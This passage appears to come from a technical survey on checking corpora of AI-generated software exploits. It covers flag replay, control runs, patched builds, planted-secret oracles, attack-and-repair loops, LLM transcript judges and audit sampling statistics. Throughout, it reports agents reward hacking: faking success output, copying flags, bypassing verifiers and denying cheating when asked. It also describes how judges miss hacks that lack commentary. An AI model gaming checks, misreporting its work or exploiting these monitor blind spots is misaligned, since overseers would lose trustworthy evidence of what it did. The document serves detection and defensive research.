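1. Rebuild the target from its original files, so that nothing remains from the first run.
2. Plant a new random flag.
3. Run the stored exploit with access to the target and nothing else.
4. Accept the example only if the exploit retrieves the new flag.

When an exploit is replayed with a new flag, the example fails if the agent remembered the old flag or found it in a published solution. Replay also catches exploits that relied on something the agent changed earlier in its run, and commands from a simulated terminal that never worked on a real machine.

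Re-running an exploit with a new flag doesn't show how the exploit gets the flag. If the setup script also writes the flag to a configuration file that anyone can read, that copy changes too, and an exploit that reads it passes every time. An exploit of a vulnerability other than the intended one also passes.

Trajectories are harder to replay than programs. An agent often reads a memory address or session token from one command's output and types it into the next, so a real attack can fail when the commands are repeated word for word. Builders can avoid this by requiring the agent to finish with a standalone script. Fixed flags, which some of CTF-Dojo's tasks use, are another obstacle. The flag may be part of an encrypted file or a compiled program, so the builder would have to regenerate the puzzle to change it.

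Some real exploits also work only part of the time, for example because they depend on how the system lays out memory. If these exploits work half the time, a single replay discards half of them, while requiring one success in three replays keeps 88%. If a false exploit passed because of a random verifier error that has a 1% chance of recurring on each replay, the looser rule keeps it about 3% of the time. Neither rule removes false exploits that rely on a consistent loophole in the verifier, because they pass on every replay.

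### Control runs

A control run gives the verifier something it should reject. In the simplest version, the builder starts the target, does nothing and runs the check. If the check passes, a success on that task is not evidence that an exploit worked. This exposes tasks where the file the exploit should create already exists, or where a server never started and so looks as if an attack had stopped it.

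Three other controls are nearly as cheap:

- A program that uses the target normally, with harmless input. If it produces the supposed effect, the effect isn't evidence of an attack. This would have exposed the PoC-Gym tasks that agents passed by creating a file through a permitted call.
- A program that prints the success marker and never contacts the target. If the verifier accepts it, the verifier is relying on the program's own report.
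- A search for the flag in everything the agent's account can read, before the agent starts. This finds the plain stray copies that replay misses, though not encoded ones.

Each control runs once per task, so the do-nothing control would take 658 short runs for CTF-Dojo, compared with about 7,900 attempts by its teacher models. Controls test the verifier, not the individual examples, so a check that rejects every control can still accept a false exploit that nobody thought to imitate.

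### Comparing vulnerable and patched builds

A builder can test whether the named vulnerability caused the effect by running the same exploit on the vulnerable software and on an otherwise identical copy with the fix.

| Vulnerable build | Patched build | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | The effect depends on something the patch changed |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The effect has another cause, or the patch is incomplete |
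| Fails | Fails | The exploit is unreliable or never worked |
| Fails | Succeeds | Someone has mixed up the builds, or the check is faulty |

This test catches many kinds of false examples, since hard-coded results, simulated vulnerabilities, benign use and flooding a server with data all tend to produce the same outcome on both builds. It would probably also have caught many of the 206 ExploitGym runs that captured the flag by another path, because patching one flaw usually leaves the others open.

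Comparing an exploit's results on the vulnerable and patched builds can mislead if the builds differ in more than the fix. An official update often bundles many changes, so an exploit might fail on it because a function was renamed, or because the update also fixed a different flaw that the exploit was using. Applying only the relevant fix to the old source code reduces this risk. The corpus builder should also run the project's own tests on the patched copy, since an exploit will also fail if the program doesn't start. CTF challenges rarely come with a patch, so someone would have to write one.

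*SmartPoC* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested a PoC generator on patched smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer assets on a blockchain. A language model reads a vulnerability report and writes a PoC, with up to five attempts to get it running. SmartPoC then picks a value that the attack should change, such as the contract's owner, and records it before and after the attack. It confirms the PoC only if the value changed and a language model judges that the change fits the report.

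For the patched tests, the researchers fixed the contracts but left the descriptions of the flaws unchanged. The model therefore wrote new PoCs for flaws that no longer existed.

| Contracts | PoCs that ran | Genuine | Confirmed after comparing values | Genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBugs, 139 vulnerable | 137 | 120 (88%) | 119 | 117 (98%) |
| FORGE, 428 vulnerable | 395 | 369 (93%) | 370 | 365 (99%) |
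| SmartBugs, 139 patched | 64 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| FORGE, 100 patched | 57 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

About half of the patched contracts yielded a PoC that ran without errors, so a clean run is very weak evidence of an attack. Comparing the values rejected all but two of these PoCs and wrongly rejected only seven genuine ones on the vulnerable contracts.

SmartPoC's precision, the share of its confirmations that are genuine, is about 98% here, but nearly every report in the vulnerable sets was true. Precision was only 75% to 80% on reports from six automatic code analysers. The contamination formula predicts part of this drop because genuine flaws were scarcer, but the false-positive rate also seems to have risen. SmartPoC confirmed 236 of 545 findings from recently published contracts. Experts judged 64 of 85 sampled confirmations genuine and 110 of 113 sampled rejections correct. Scaling up those samples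 implies that SmartPoC confirmed roughly 16% of the false findings, compared with about 1% of the patched contracts. Vague reports seem to be one cause. For the analyser with the shortest reports, 14 of 20 false confirmations arose because the model had misread the description. A corpus builder who starts from one-line CVE entries should expect precision closer to 75% to 80% than to 98%.

Chen and colleagues also warn that a PoC can change the meaning of the target. A model may redefine one of the contract's functions inside the PoC and add the flaw there, much like the simulated vulnerabilities in PoC-Gym. SmartPoC compares the function names in the PoC with those in the project and removes duplicates before running anything. The researchers accept that subtler changes can escape this filter. Running the PoC against both builds would catch many of them, since the model's version of the function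 is equally vulnerable in each.

### Repeating the run without the generator's logs

Replay needs a clear signal such as a flag, but many bugs have no standard sign of success. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ANYPoC*, handle such cases by giving the re-run to a separate agent. The system takes a report of a possible bug, in security or otherwise, and tries to produce a PoC for it. An analyser reads the code and rejects reports that are clearly wrong, and a generator writes and runs a PoC. A checker, which can't see the generator's reasoning, then does the following:

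1. It reads the report, the PoC and the generator's logs, and states what a successful run should show, such as a particular sanitizer error.
2. It copies the PoC into a fresh workspace, runs it and collects new logs.
3. It looks for the expected sign in the new logs, with instructions to believe its own run over the generator's claims.

The checker also rejects PoCs that depend on unrealistic settings. The team tested AnyPoC on 192 reports, half of them false, about large projects such as Firefox and SQLite, and compared it with ordinary coding agents using the same models. The team judged every PoC by hand.

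| System | PoCs produced | Valid | Share invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 186 | 43 | 77% |
| AnyPoC with the same model | 82 | 62 | 24% |
| Codex | 169 | 47 | 72% |
| AnyPoC with the same model | 67 | 61 | 9% |

The ordinary agents produced a PoC for 96% and 85% of the false reports. Half of those reports came from a pool that AnyPoC had already rejected, which favours AnyPoC. But it did about as well on the other half, rejecting 40 and 47 of the 48 reports.

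Re-execution accounts for only a small part of AnyPoC's rejections. On average, AnyPoC rejected 87 of the 96 false reports. The analyser rejected 62.5 before a PoC was written, the generator gave up on 18, and the checker rejected 6.5. For auditing an existing corpus, the more useful figure is the checker's rejection rate on the false PoCs that reached it, which was 6.5 of 15.5, or about 42%. Those PoCs had already passed two agents, so the checker would probably catch a larger share of the false PoCs in an unfiltered corpus.

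The checker is still a language model, and it reads the generator's logs before it decides what to look for. If those logs contain a plausible but irrelevant error, it may treat that error as the expected sign and reproduce it. A builder could guard against this by having the checker write down the expected sign from the report alone. AnyPoC also roughly doubled the cost per report, from $2.42 to $5.02 with Claude Code's model.

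### Planted secrets and separate machines

Evidence is stronger if the agent can't produce it without affecting the target. *ULYSSES* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for web applications based on this idea. An agent tries to exploit a running application, and a separate program, the oracle, decides whether it succeeded. Before each run, the oracle plants secrets in the target, such as a random string in a protected file.

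The agent works on one machine. The target application and the oracle are on another, along with two listeners, which are programs that wait for incoming connections. The network lets the agent contact the application and the oracle but not the listeners. A connection to a listener must therefore have come from the second machine, which means the agent made the application do something.

| Effect | Evidence | What the oracle checks |
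|---|---|---|
| Reading a protected file | The file's contents | They match the planted secret |
| Creating a file | The file's location | The expected file is on the target |
| Reading the database | Values from the database | They match a row chosen in advance |
| Changing the database | The new value | The chosen row now holds it |
| Bypassing login | A session token | The target's secret key validates it |
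| Gaining administrator rights | An administrator's token | It opens an administrator-only page |
| Sending data out | A message with planted data | It reaches the data listener |
| Running commands | A connection from the target | It reaches the command listener |

When an attempt fails, the oracle can return feedback on what was wrong with the evidence, but it never reveals the secret. A false exploit that prints a success message or attacks its own copy of the application therefore doesn't obtain the secret.

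Oke and colleagues tested the system on 25 real vulnerabilities. It proved 10 when the agent received the facts in the public advisory, including the affected component but no method of attack. Four of the 10 had no previously published exploit. Without the advisory, the agent proved only 4. They ran each condition once per vulnerability, so the exact numbers could easily shift if the test were repeated.

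On a separate set of artificial test cases, the researchers let agents judge their own exploits. Only 42% of the full system's claimed successes were real, and only 19% of a simpler agent's. They report 100% precision for the oracle, but this is true by definition, because an exploit counts as real only if the oracle detected its effect.

The final scripts are less reliable than the oracle's verdict. In one script printed in the paper, the function reports success for any response except a particular error message. If a builder stored these scripts and later used the scripts' own messages as the check, the original weakness would return.

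The oracle does not check whether the intended flaw caused the effect. The researchers call it "mechanism blind" because it accepts any vulnerability that exposes the planted file. For the 10 proofs, they also checked that the successful request matched the advisory's page address, type of injection and login requirement, and they inspected every script by hand. These additional checks provide decent evidence that the 10 proofs used the right flaw. However, two flaws could share a page and a type of injection, and only a test on a patched build would tell them apart.

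Ulysses also leaves out attacks that produce none of its eight effects, including those that make a server stop responding and those that corrupt memory. It would therefore be of little use for a corpus of binary exploits.

### Verifiers written for one vulnerability

A general oracle accepts any flaw that has the right effect. *CVE-Genie* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) instead has a language model write a separate verifier for each CVE. The system rebuilds the vulnerable software and writes an exploit, then writes the verifier, which runs the exploit and releases a flag only if it detects a sign specific to that vulnerability. For a missing permission check, for example, the verifier adds a record to the database, runs the exploit without logging in and confirms that the record is gone. CVE-Genie reproduced 428 of 841 recent CVEs, at an average cost of $2.77 each.

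In the paper's worked example, the vulnerability makes a text-processing library call itself until Python stops it with an error. The initial verifier only looked for the error's name in the exploit's output, so a program could pass by printing that name. Another language model, the critic, reviewed the verifier and flagged this flaw. The revised verifier checks that a vulnerable release of the library is installed and accepts the error only if it arose in the library's own code.

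The revised verifier is an improvement, but it runs the exploit inside its own process, so a false exploit could interfere with the check. The flag is a fixed string in the verifier's code, not a secret planted in the target, so capturing it proves at most that the exploit met the condition for releasing it.

Another risk is that the model writes the verifier after the exploit and can see the exploit while writing it. If the exploit doesn't yield the flag, the system treats the verifier as wrong and requests a new one, up to five times, so a false exploit has several chances to get a verifier that accepts it. The critic is the main protection. Ullah and colleagues removed it in a test on 15 CVEs that the full system had reproduced reliably. Only 8 still succeeded, and false reproductions rose by 47%, which matches the other 7 of 15. It would be safer to write the verifier from the advisory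 before any exploit exists and test the verifier on the patched software.

Setting up the target incorrectly can also make a sound verifier useless. The models sometimes built a simplified imitation of the project when the real one wouldn't install, or installed the latest release of a package instead of the vulnerable one. CVE-Genie has a separate critic for the setup stage. A one-line version check can catch the wrong-version mistake.

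### Testing a verifier before collecting data

Fuzzing means feeding a program many generated inputs to find ones it handles badly. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to verifiers. The procedure needs two versions of a check, one lenient and one strict, and a set of wrong answers made by altering correct ones in known ways. Any wrong answer that the lenient version accepts and the strict one rejects points to a specific repair.

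Ray used small tasks in three areas and deliberately included common mistakes in the lenient checks. The lenient checks accepted 83% of wrong answers in mathematics, 87% in tool calls (structured requests from a model to other software) and 56% in short programs. The strict checks accepted none, but Ray designed them to reject the same kinds of error, so this result doesn't show that they would stop an unfamiliar one.

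In one series of repairs to a check for programs, the original lenient version accepted 55 of 100 wrong answers. It accepted 26 once it checked the program's return value and stopped counting printed text as a result. Adding hidden tests reduced this to zero. Further checks on function names and time limits made no difference on these cases. A builder could test a check for exploits in the same way, using wrong answers modelled on the five kinds of failure in PoC-Gym.

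The test set needs correct answers as well. When Ray tried an existing open-source validator on 80 wrong tool calls, it accepted none of them. But it had failed to parse any of the calls, so the test didn't show whether it could distinguish correct calls from wrong ones.

A pair of checks can also label the examples in a corpus of reward hacks. In the coding problems behind EleutherAI's work on flawed verifiers, every problem has a secure validator and a vulnerable one with a single known weakness. The combination gives each solution a label:

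| Vulnerable validator | Secure validator | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | Correct solution |
| Accepts | Rejects | Reward hack |
| Rejects | Rejects | Failure |

This separates honest solutions from hacks without using the instruction to cheat as the label, which was wrong for a quarter of the rewarded runs in Terminal Wrench. However, a model that cheats but also produces correct code still counts as honest. A solution can also land in the "hack" row because of bad programming, such as handling only the cases in a small test suite. EleutherAI excluded two of its ten test categories from the main analysis because this happened too often in them.

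The reasoning in its experiments suggests that accidental hacks can be common. Early in one training run, the model's reasoning contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" in 35 of 56 successful hacks. Later in the run, this was true of only about one in six. The pair of validators labels solutions by what they do, regardless of what the model intended, which matters if deliberate cheating is what spreads to other behaviour.

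### Attack-and-repair loops and the cost of strictness

Builders can only write controls for the loopholes they think of. Zhong and colleagues use language models to look for more. A hacker agent, which can read the verifier's code, tries to pass a task without doing it. A fixer changes the verifier to block the exploit. A solver then attempts the task honestly, and the system keeps the change only if the solver passes. The loop stops after ten rounds, or earlier if the hacker fails three times in a row. Fixers can share general repairs between tasks that use the same testing code.

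The team ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash on 77 Terminal Bench tasks and then tested the repaired verifiers with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. The figures below exclude passing attacks that a judge classified as legitimate solutions, and a few honest runs that it classified as hacks.

| | Original verifiers | Repaired verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that passed | 31.5% | 12.7% |
| Honest attempts that passed | 75.2% | 64.8% |

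The loop blocked more than half of the successful attacks but also lost about one in seven honest passes. Published human-devised tricks were harder to stop, with their success rate falling only from 50% to 39%, before any filtering by the judge.

The corpus in the earlier example was 17% false because the teacher had a 5% chance of a genuine pass and a 1% chance of a spurious one. If both rates fell in the same proportions as in the table, they would become 4.3% and 0.4%. Contamination would drop to about 9%, and the corpus would be about a fifth smaller. This is only an illustration, because the attack rates come from agents instructed to cheat, but for most builders the lower contamination would be worth the lost examples.

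However, the honest solutions lost are unlikely to be a random sample. In one task, where the agent had to debug a statistical classifier, the fixer added a test that compared part of the calculation with a reference. The test blocked faked results but also rejected correct solutions that used a standard technique absent from the reference. A corpus filtered this way would contain fewer unusual approaches, which are some of the most valuable examples in a collection of exploits.

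Stricter checks can reject far more honest solutions when they aren't tested against realistic ones. On KernelBench, where models write fast code for graphics processors, the team saved money by replacing the solver with one stored solution per task. The final verifier blocked every attack in the evaluation, but it also rejected every honest solution from two strong models because they used a standard method that the stored solutions didn't. After one further edit relaxed two checks, the verifier accepted 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest solutions and 92% of Claude Opus 4.7's, and still blocked all of the attacks. Reviewing what a verifier rejects can therefore prevent many of these mistaken rejections.

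Stricter checks of the final state cannot fix some tasks. For example, one task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the task's container the result looks identical to an ordinary deletion. Only the record of the agent's actions can show whether it overwrote the file.

### Which tests to run first

| How the false example arises | Best executable test | When the test fails |
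|---|---|---|
| The program prints its own success message | Control that only prints the message | The exploit fakes a subtler sign |
| The program attacks its own copy of the flaw | Patched build | The two builds differ in other ways |
| The program uses the target normally | Control with harmless use, or patched build | The control doesn't cover the same function |
| The effect comes from a different flaw or from overload | Patched build | The update also fixes the other flaw |
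| The agent copied or remembered the flag | Replay with a new flag | The task's flag can't be changed |
| The agent found a stray copy of the flag | Search for the flag before the run | The copy is encoded |
| A model invented the terminal output | Replay on a real target | No real target exists |
| The verifier made a random error | Repeated replay | The error is common |
| A hack in a reward-hack corpus is really an honest solution | Paired validators | The solution is wrong by accident |
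| The teacher followed a hint | None | |

Re-running an exploit can't reveal whether a hint influenced the agent, because the exploit works either way. For the same reason, it can't reveal whether the agent copied a working attack from a walkthrough.

A small team should start with control runs on every task, before running any attempts, and repair or drop the tasks that fail. For real vulnerabilities with a known fix, the team should then run each accepted exploit on a clean vulnerable build with a new secret, and again on the patched build. The first run is itself a replay, so the two runs together catch most of the failures in the table. Competition challenges rarely have a patch, so the best substitute is to search for stray flags and then replay each accepted exploit with a new flag. CTF-Dojo's final set would need 486 replays, far fewer than the number of attempts that produced it.

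An attack-and-repair loop makes more sense for a team that plans to reuse its tasks for many rounds of sampling. Zhong and colleagues estimate that all their repair and evaluation runs cost about $5,000 in model use. Whichever tests a team chooses, it should keep the rejected examples and inspect a few dozen by hand. This is the easiest way to find out whether a stricter check is removing false exploits or real but unfamiliar ones.

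## Reviewing transcripts and estimating the contamination that remains

A trajectory records the agent's searches, commands and outputs, so reviewers can often use it to tell whether the agent copied an exploit. They can't tell this by re-running the exploit. When AISI reviewed 6,390 attempts at its own CTF tasks, many of the transcripts were longer than 10,000 words. At 10,000 words each, CTF-Dojo's 486 trajectories would total nearly five million words. Builders can leave most of the reading to a judge, a language model that decides whether the agent achieved each success in the intended way. People then check the judge's decisions and estimate how many unintended successes it missed.

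### What to give the judge

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the tool behind its search for cheating in its own logs. Each reviewing model receives:

- a rubric that lists the known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count, and a category for anything else;
- the full transcript, including tool calls and their outputs;
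- the original score and the intended solution, such as a reference patch or a walkthrough.

Three models review each transcript. For every kind of cheating it finds, a model gives a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. It can also mark cases where the cheating led directly to the solution. CAISI reported the cases with an average confidence of at least 5. That threshold can exclude cheating that only one model finds. Even if that model gives a confidence of 10, the average is only 3.3 if the other two count as zero. A builder with time for extra reading should probably check those transcripts too.

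CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains how the team developed the rubric. They first had the model reviewers flag too much, for example every internet search or every success that differed from the expected solution, because people can discard false alarms but never see the cases the reviewers miss. The team then read the flagged transcripts, tightened the rubric and kept their own labels for testing later versions. When the reviewers disagreed, it was often because a rule was unclear.

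Reference solutions helped the judge models a great deal on CTF challenges. Without them, the models kept mistaking the intended route for a shortcut, because organisers hide flags in so many ways. In a corpus like CTF-Dojo, most challenges have no matching writeup, so a judge would usually have to work out the intended attack itself.

The rubric also has to cover an agent that tries a shortcut, abandons it and then carries out a real attack. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) found that benchmarks label such runs inconsistently. For its own corpus of 456 trajectories, three people labelled each one independently under one specification and then settled their disagreements. An exploit corpus needs one label for whether the agent tried a shortcut and another for whether the shortcut produced the success, because only the latter makes the example spurious.

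Human reviewers need to read the middle of a transcript as well as its ends. In the trajectories with reward hacking, the median first attempt came 60% of the way through the run and the median first success came at 76%.

### Judging what the agent did

An agent's description of its work can be wrong, so a judge should rely on the commands and the submitted files. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,300 attempts at 20 long programming projects this way. Its judge read the trajectory, the submitted files and the verifier's output, then gave each attempt a suspicion score from 0 to 1.

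| Suspicion score | Meaning | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Honest work, or minor anomalies | 1,121 |
| 0.3 to 0.85 | The agent tried something like an exploit but didn't submit it | 47 |
| 0.85 and above | The submitted work contained a deliberate bypass of the verifier | 132 |

None of the 132 bypasses earned a reward, so a builder who kept only the passing attempts would have kept none of the hacks the judge found.

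This is weaker evidence of a clean corpus than it looks. The judge could read the results of the benchmark verifiers' checks for known tricks, which made bypasses that the verifier caught easier to find than those that got through. A corpus contains only attempts that got through. Desai and colleagues didn't measure how often their judge missed an exploit, and they treat their rates as lower bounds. Anyone testing a judge for use on a corpus should test it on accepted trajectories.

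### ExploitGym's test against experts

Wang and colleagues provide the best validation so far on real exploits. They used two agents as judges, one running GPT-5.5 and the other Claude Opus 4.6, and the judges only had to decide whether an exploit used the named vulnerability. Each judge received the trajectory, the exploit files, a description of the vulnerability and an input that triggers it.

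Two of the researchers independently labelled 59 trajectories that had captured a flag, and excluded one that neither could decide. Of the remaining 58 trajectories, 30 had used the intended vulnerability and 28 had not. GPT-5.5's labels matched the researchers' on all 58, and Claude's matched on 56. In both of its errors, Claude accepted an exploit for an unrelated bug, and errors of this kind leave false examples in a corpus.

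These are very good results, but we can estimate a judge's miss rate only from the 28 spurious trajectories. At 95% confidence, a judge that caught all 28 could still miss up to 10% of spurious trajectories in general, and one that missed two could miss up to 21%.

Both judges then scored 313 captured flags from the main experiments. The team accepted the 294 verdicts on which they agreed and sent the other 19 flags for human review. In each disagreement one judge must be wrong, so the two made at least 19 errors between them. They may also have made the same mistake on some of the 294, and nobody would have noticed.

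The other 262 flags came from Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. Only the Claude judge scored them, and it accepted 172. If it missed spurious exploits at the rate seen in the expert test, about seven of the 172 (4%) are false.

Claude Opus 4.6 judged its own runs in some of these cases. This may not matter much, since *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges were more lenient towards models from their own family and found no significant effect.

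Their work also shows that a high overall agreement rate can hide disagreement on a particular task. They gave agents three machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, and their two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, almost the same as in ExploitGym. But on the task where the data had no real pattern to learn, one judge flagged 11.7% of runs and the other 21.0%. Agents on that task often read the test answers, and the judges had to decide whether the submitted solution had used them. A builder should therefore check agreement separately for each kind of task.

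### Detection without the agent's commentary

Bercovich and colleagues measured how much a judge depends on what the agent writes about its own actions. They made three versions of each hack in Terminal Wrench and had GPT-5.4 score these versions and the honest comparison runs for suspiciousness. Someone building a corpus of software exploits could use the same kind of judge to remove hacks.

| Version of the hack | AUC | Hacks caught at a 5% false-alarm rate |
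|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 | 82% |
| Commentary rewritten to remove open mentions of hacking | 0.95 | 62% |
| Commentary removed, leaving commands and outputs | 0.92 | 44% |

The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hack scores higher than a randomly chosen honest run. It falls only slightly, while the share of hacks caught almost halves. The share caught is more useful to a builder, who has to pick a single threshold, usually one that discards few genuine examples, while the AUC averages over every possible threshold.

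Two features of the experiment limit how far these figures apply elsewhere. The honest runs have the same average score in all three rows, so they seem to have kept their commentary throughout. The 44% therefore applies to silent hacks among honest runs with commentary, and could differ in a corpus where every run is silent. The agents were also told to cheat and probably discussed it more openly than an agent that cheats unprompted, which would make the 82% optimistic.

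The middle row is relevant to corpora like CTF-Dojo, whose teachers had instructions not to mention their hints.

Asking the agent whether it cheated isn't a reliable check. AISI found that models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat when asked, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some called the action permitted, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning was unreliable too. Models often cheated without writing any reasoning about it, and some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Claude Opus 4.7, which chooses when to write out its reasoning, rarely did so for the action that counted as cheating.

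Some corpora contain little commentary. In AISI's earlier review of CTF transcripts, more than three quarters of one model's commentary messages were empty. A builder should still give the judge any commentary that exists, but should also test the judge on transcripts without commentary. A large drop in performance means that the judge relies heavily on agents admitting what they did.

### Why judges' results differ

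| Test set | What the judge received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | The named flaw, a triggering input, the trajectory and the exploit | Caught 26 and 28 of 28 spurious exploits, with no false alarms |
| Terminal Wrench | The trajectory with commentary | Caught 82%, with 5% false alarms |
| Terminal Wrench | Commands and outputs only | Caught 44%, with 5% false alarms |
| TRACE | One trajectory at a time | Detection rate of 45% |
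| TRACE | Several trajectories to compare | Detection rate of 63% |
| BenchShield | The task, the trajectory and the outcome | Caught 35%, with 62.5% false alarms |

Reference information probably explains much of the gap between ExploitGym and the rest. ExploitGym's judges could compare the exploit with a specific flaw, whereas a judge looking for anything suspicious first has to work out what an honest solution would look like.

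The BenchShield result is worse than chance, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. The judge's definition of hacking may have differed from the annotators'. Zheng and colleagues' full system also uses records from the evaluation software, such as which files reached the verifier and where the reward came from. It was right in 96% of the cases it decided, or 84% if its 18 undecided cases out of 144 count as failures. The comparison with the transcript-only judge is loose because the two were tested on different runs, and 34 of the 144 simply executed the task's reference solution. Still, these records are easy to keep during data collection and may be impossible to recover later.

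Judges also recognise some shortcuts much more easily than others. Quan and colleagues tested six judges on 5,021 examples. The four strongest judges with complete results were 98–100% accurate on examples where a model rewrote the code that computes its reward. They were 54–72% accurate on changes to the surrounding environment, such as a test's time limit, though there were at most 43 such examples. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* reports that judges struggle more when spotting a hack depends on the meaning of the code than when it depends on the form. Spotting an exploit of the wrong vulnerability probably depends on meaning, since the code is a working attack.

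Judges also do worse on long trajectories. The same four judges were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two sources made up of multi-step tool use than on the others, and the share of hacks they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. Those two sources differ from the others in several ways, so length may not be the cause. But they resemble exploit trajectories more closely than the short examples do, so a builder should expect results closer to the ones on those two sources.

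Access to reasoning can make a judge worse. When Quan and colleagues removed the reasoning from transcripts, the AUC of Qwen 3.5 Flash fell from 0.977 to 0.950, but a much smaller Qwen model's AUC rose from 0.779 to 0.849. The extra text may have made the evidence harder for the small model to find, or the agent's explanations may have misled it. When Qwen 3.5 Flash picked out suspicious excerpts and scored only those, its AUC was 0.958, nearly as high as with full transcripts. When a weaker model chose the excerpts, the AUC fell to 0.879, so saving money on that step is risky.

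The TRACE result suggests that builders could improve exploit corpora with little extra work by showing the judge several attempts at the same task together, since they usually have these already. Failed attempts are worth including because, if every passing attempt used the same loophole, comparing only those would make the loophole look normal.

### How much contamination a judge leaves behind

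Let *c* be the contamination rate before filtering, *s* the share of spurious examples that the judge flags, and *f* the share of genuine examples that it flags by mistake. If the builder drops everything flagged, the new contamination rate is

*c*′ = *c*(1 − *s*) / [*c*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *c*)(1 − *f*)].

Suppose a corpus has 10,000 examples, of which 1,000 are spurious. A judge with Terminal Wrench's 82% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate removes about 824 spurious examples and 450 genuine ones. That leaves 176 spurious examples among 8,726, or 2.0%. A judge with the same false-alarm rate that catches 44% of spurious examples leaves 560 among 9,110, or 6.1%.

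| Contamination before filtering | Judge catches 82% | Judge catches 62% | Judge catches 44% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| 36% | 9.5% | 18.4% | 24.9% |

The last row starts from the contamination rate ExploitGym would have had if the flag were the only check. At that rate, almost 10% of the corpus is still false after filtering with even the better judge. Executable checks should therefore run first where they are available, so that the judge has fewer false exploits to catch.

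In the 10% corpus, the weaker judge discards 450 genuine examples and 440 spurious ones. A builder with enough time can recover most of the genuine examples by having people read the flagged ones before any are dropped, but the spurious examples that the judge missed will stay in the corpus.

A second judge helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. If two judges each caught 82% of false exploits independently, dropping every example that either one flagged would reduce 10% contamination to 0.4%, but would also discard nearly 10% of the genuine examples. In practice, both judges read the same text and probably miss many of the same cases. A detector that uses other evidence, such as the gradients an example produces during training, may help more than a second judge.

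### How many examples to check by hand

The formula needs values for *s* and *f*, and figures from another corpus may not apply. A manual audit measures the remaining contamination directly. AISI recommends a sampling procedure that puts a statistical bound on how common a problem is, and notes that it only spot-checked the automated scanners in its own review.

The audit should use a random sample of what remains after filtering. If a share *c* of a large corpus is spurious, the chance that *n* random examples are all genuine is (1 − *c*)^*n*. To rule out contamination of 1% or more with 95% confidence, this must be at most 5% when *c* is 1%:

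*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1.

The auditor therefore needs 299 examples, all genuine.

A small corpus needs fewer because each example the auditor reads leaves fewer unread. In a corpus of 486, contamination above 1% means at least five spurious examples. The chance that a random sample of *n* misses all five is

C(481, *n*) / C(486, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. This is 5.01% for 218 examples and 4.92% for 219, so the auditor needs 219, or 45% of the corpus. A random 20%, the share that Zhuo and colleagues checked for leftover hints, would miss all five about a third of the time.

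This test is demanding, because a large corpus with 0.5% contamination has only a 22% chance of producing 299 genuine examples in a row. To support the same claim, auditors need 473 examples if they allow one spurious example in the sample, and 628 if they allow two. They must choose the sample size in advance, because reading until the result looks good invalidates the 95% confidence level.

For most builders, an estimate is more useful than a pass/fail result. If six of 299 examples are spurious, the best estimate is 2.0%, with a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 4.3%. This estimate may be enough to decide whether the corpus is fit for its purpose, and the six examples show what the judge overlooked. If the builder changes the judge in response, the next audit needs a fresh sample.

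### Sampling by task

False examples tend to cluster by task because loopholes are often tied to particular tasks. Desai and colleagues identified reward hacking as the main reason for 81 failed runs across ten of their tasks, and 44 of those runs came from just two tasks.

Suppose a corpus has 100 tasks with 50 accepted trajectories each, and every trajectory from two of the tasks uses a loophole. The contamination rate is 2%. An audit's result depends heavily on how the auditor divides the trajectories they read among the tasks.

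| Audit | Transcripts read | Chance of missing both loopholes |
|---|---|---|
| Every trajectory from six random tasks | 300 | 88% |
| 100 random trajectories | 100 | 13% |
| One random trajectory from every task | 100 | 0% |

Reading whole tasks saves effort because the reviewer has to understand each task only once, but the 300 transcripts then amount to only six independent observations of the corpus, and the calculation that gave 299 doesn't apply to them. A simple random sample remains valid when false examples cluster, though the reviewer will read some transcripts from tasks already covered.

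Reviewing one trajectory per task in CTF-Dojo would require reading at most 274 transcripts, only 55 more than the random sample. This would find any loophole that affects all of a task's accepted trajectories, but it could miss one that affects only some of them.

Tasks often contribute different numbers of trajectories, so the auditor has to weight the results. If task *i* has *M*ᵢ accepted trajectories, and *e*ᵢ is 1 when the one that the auditor read is spurious and 0 otherwise, the estimated contamination rate is

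Σ *M*ᵢ*e*ᵢ / Σ *M*ᵢ.

Without the weights, a loophole in a task with 50 trajectories would count the same as one in a task with a single trajectory. After finding a spurious example, the auditor should read the other trajectories from the same task and check any tasks that share its testing code.

### When the reviewer makes mistakes

The sample sizes so far assume that reviewers recognise every spurious example. If they catch only a share *s*, the chance that they find none in *n* examples rises to (1 − *cs*)^*n*. At a 90% catch rate, ruling out 1% contamination takes 332 examples instead of 299. At 80% it takes 373, and at 44%, 680.

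False alarms raise the contamination estimate. A reviewer who wrongly flags 2% of genuine examples would report about six problems in a clean sample of 299, so a second person should confirm each flagged example.

A builder might also want to estimate contamination from the share of the corpus that a judge flags, *a*. Since *a* = *cs* + (1 − *c*)*f*, the contamination rate is

*c* = (*a* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

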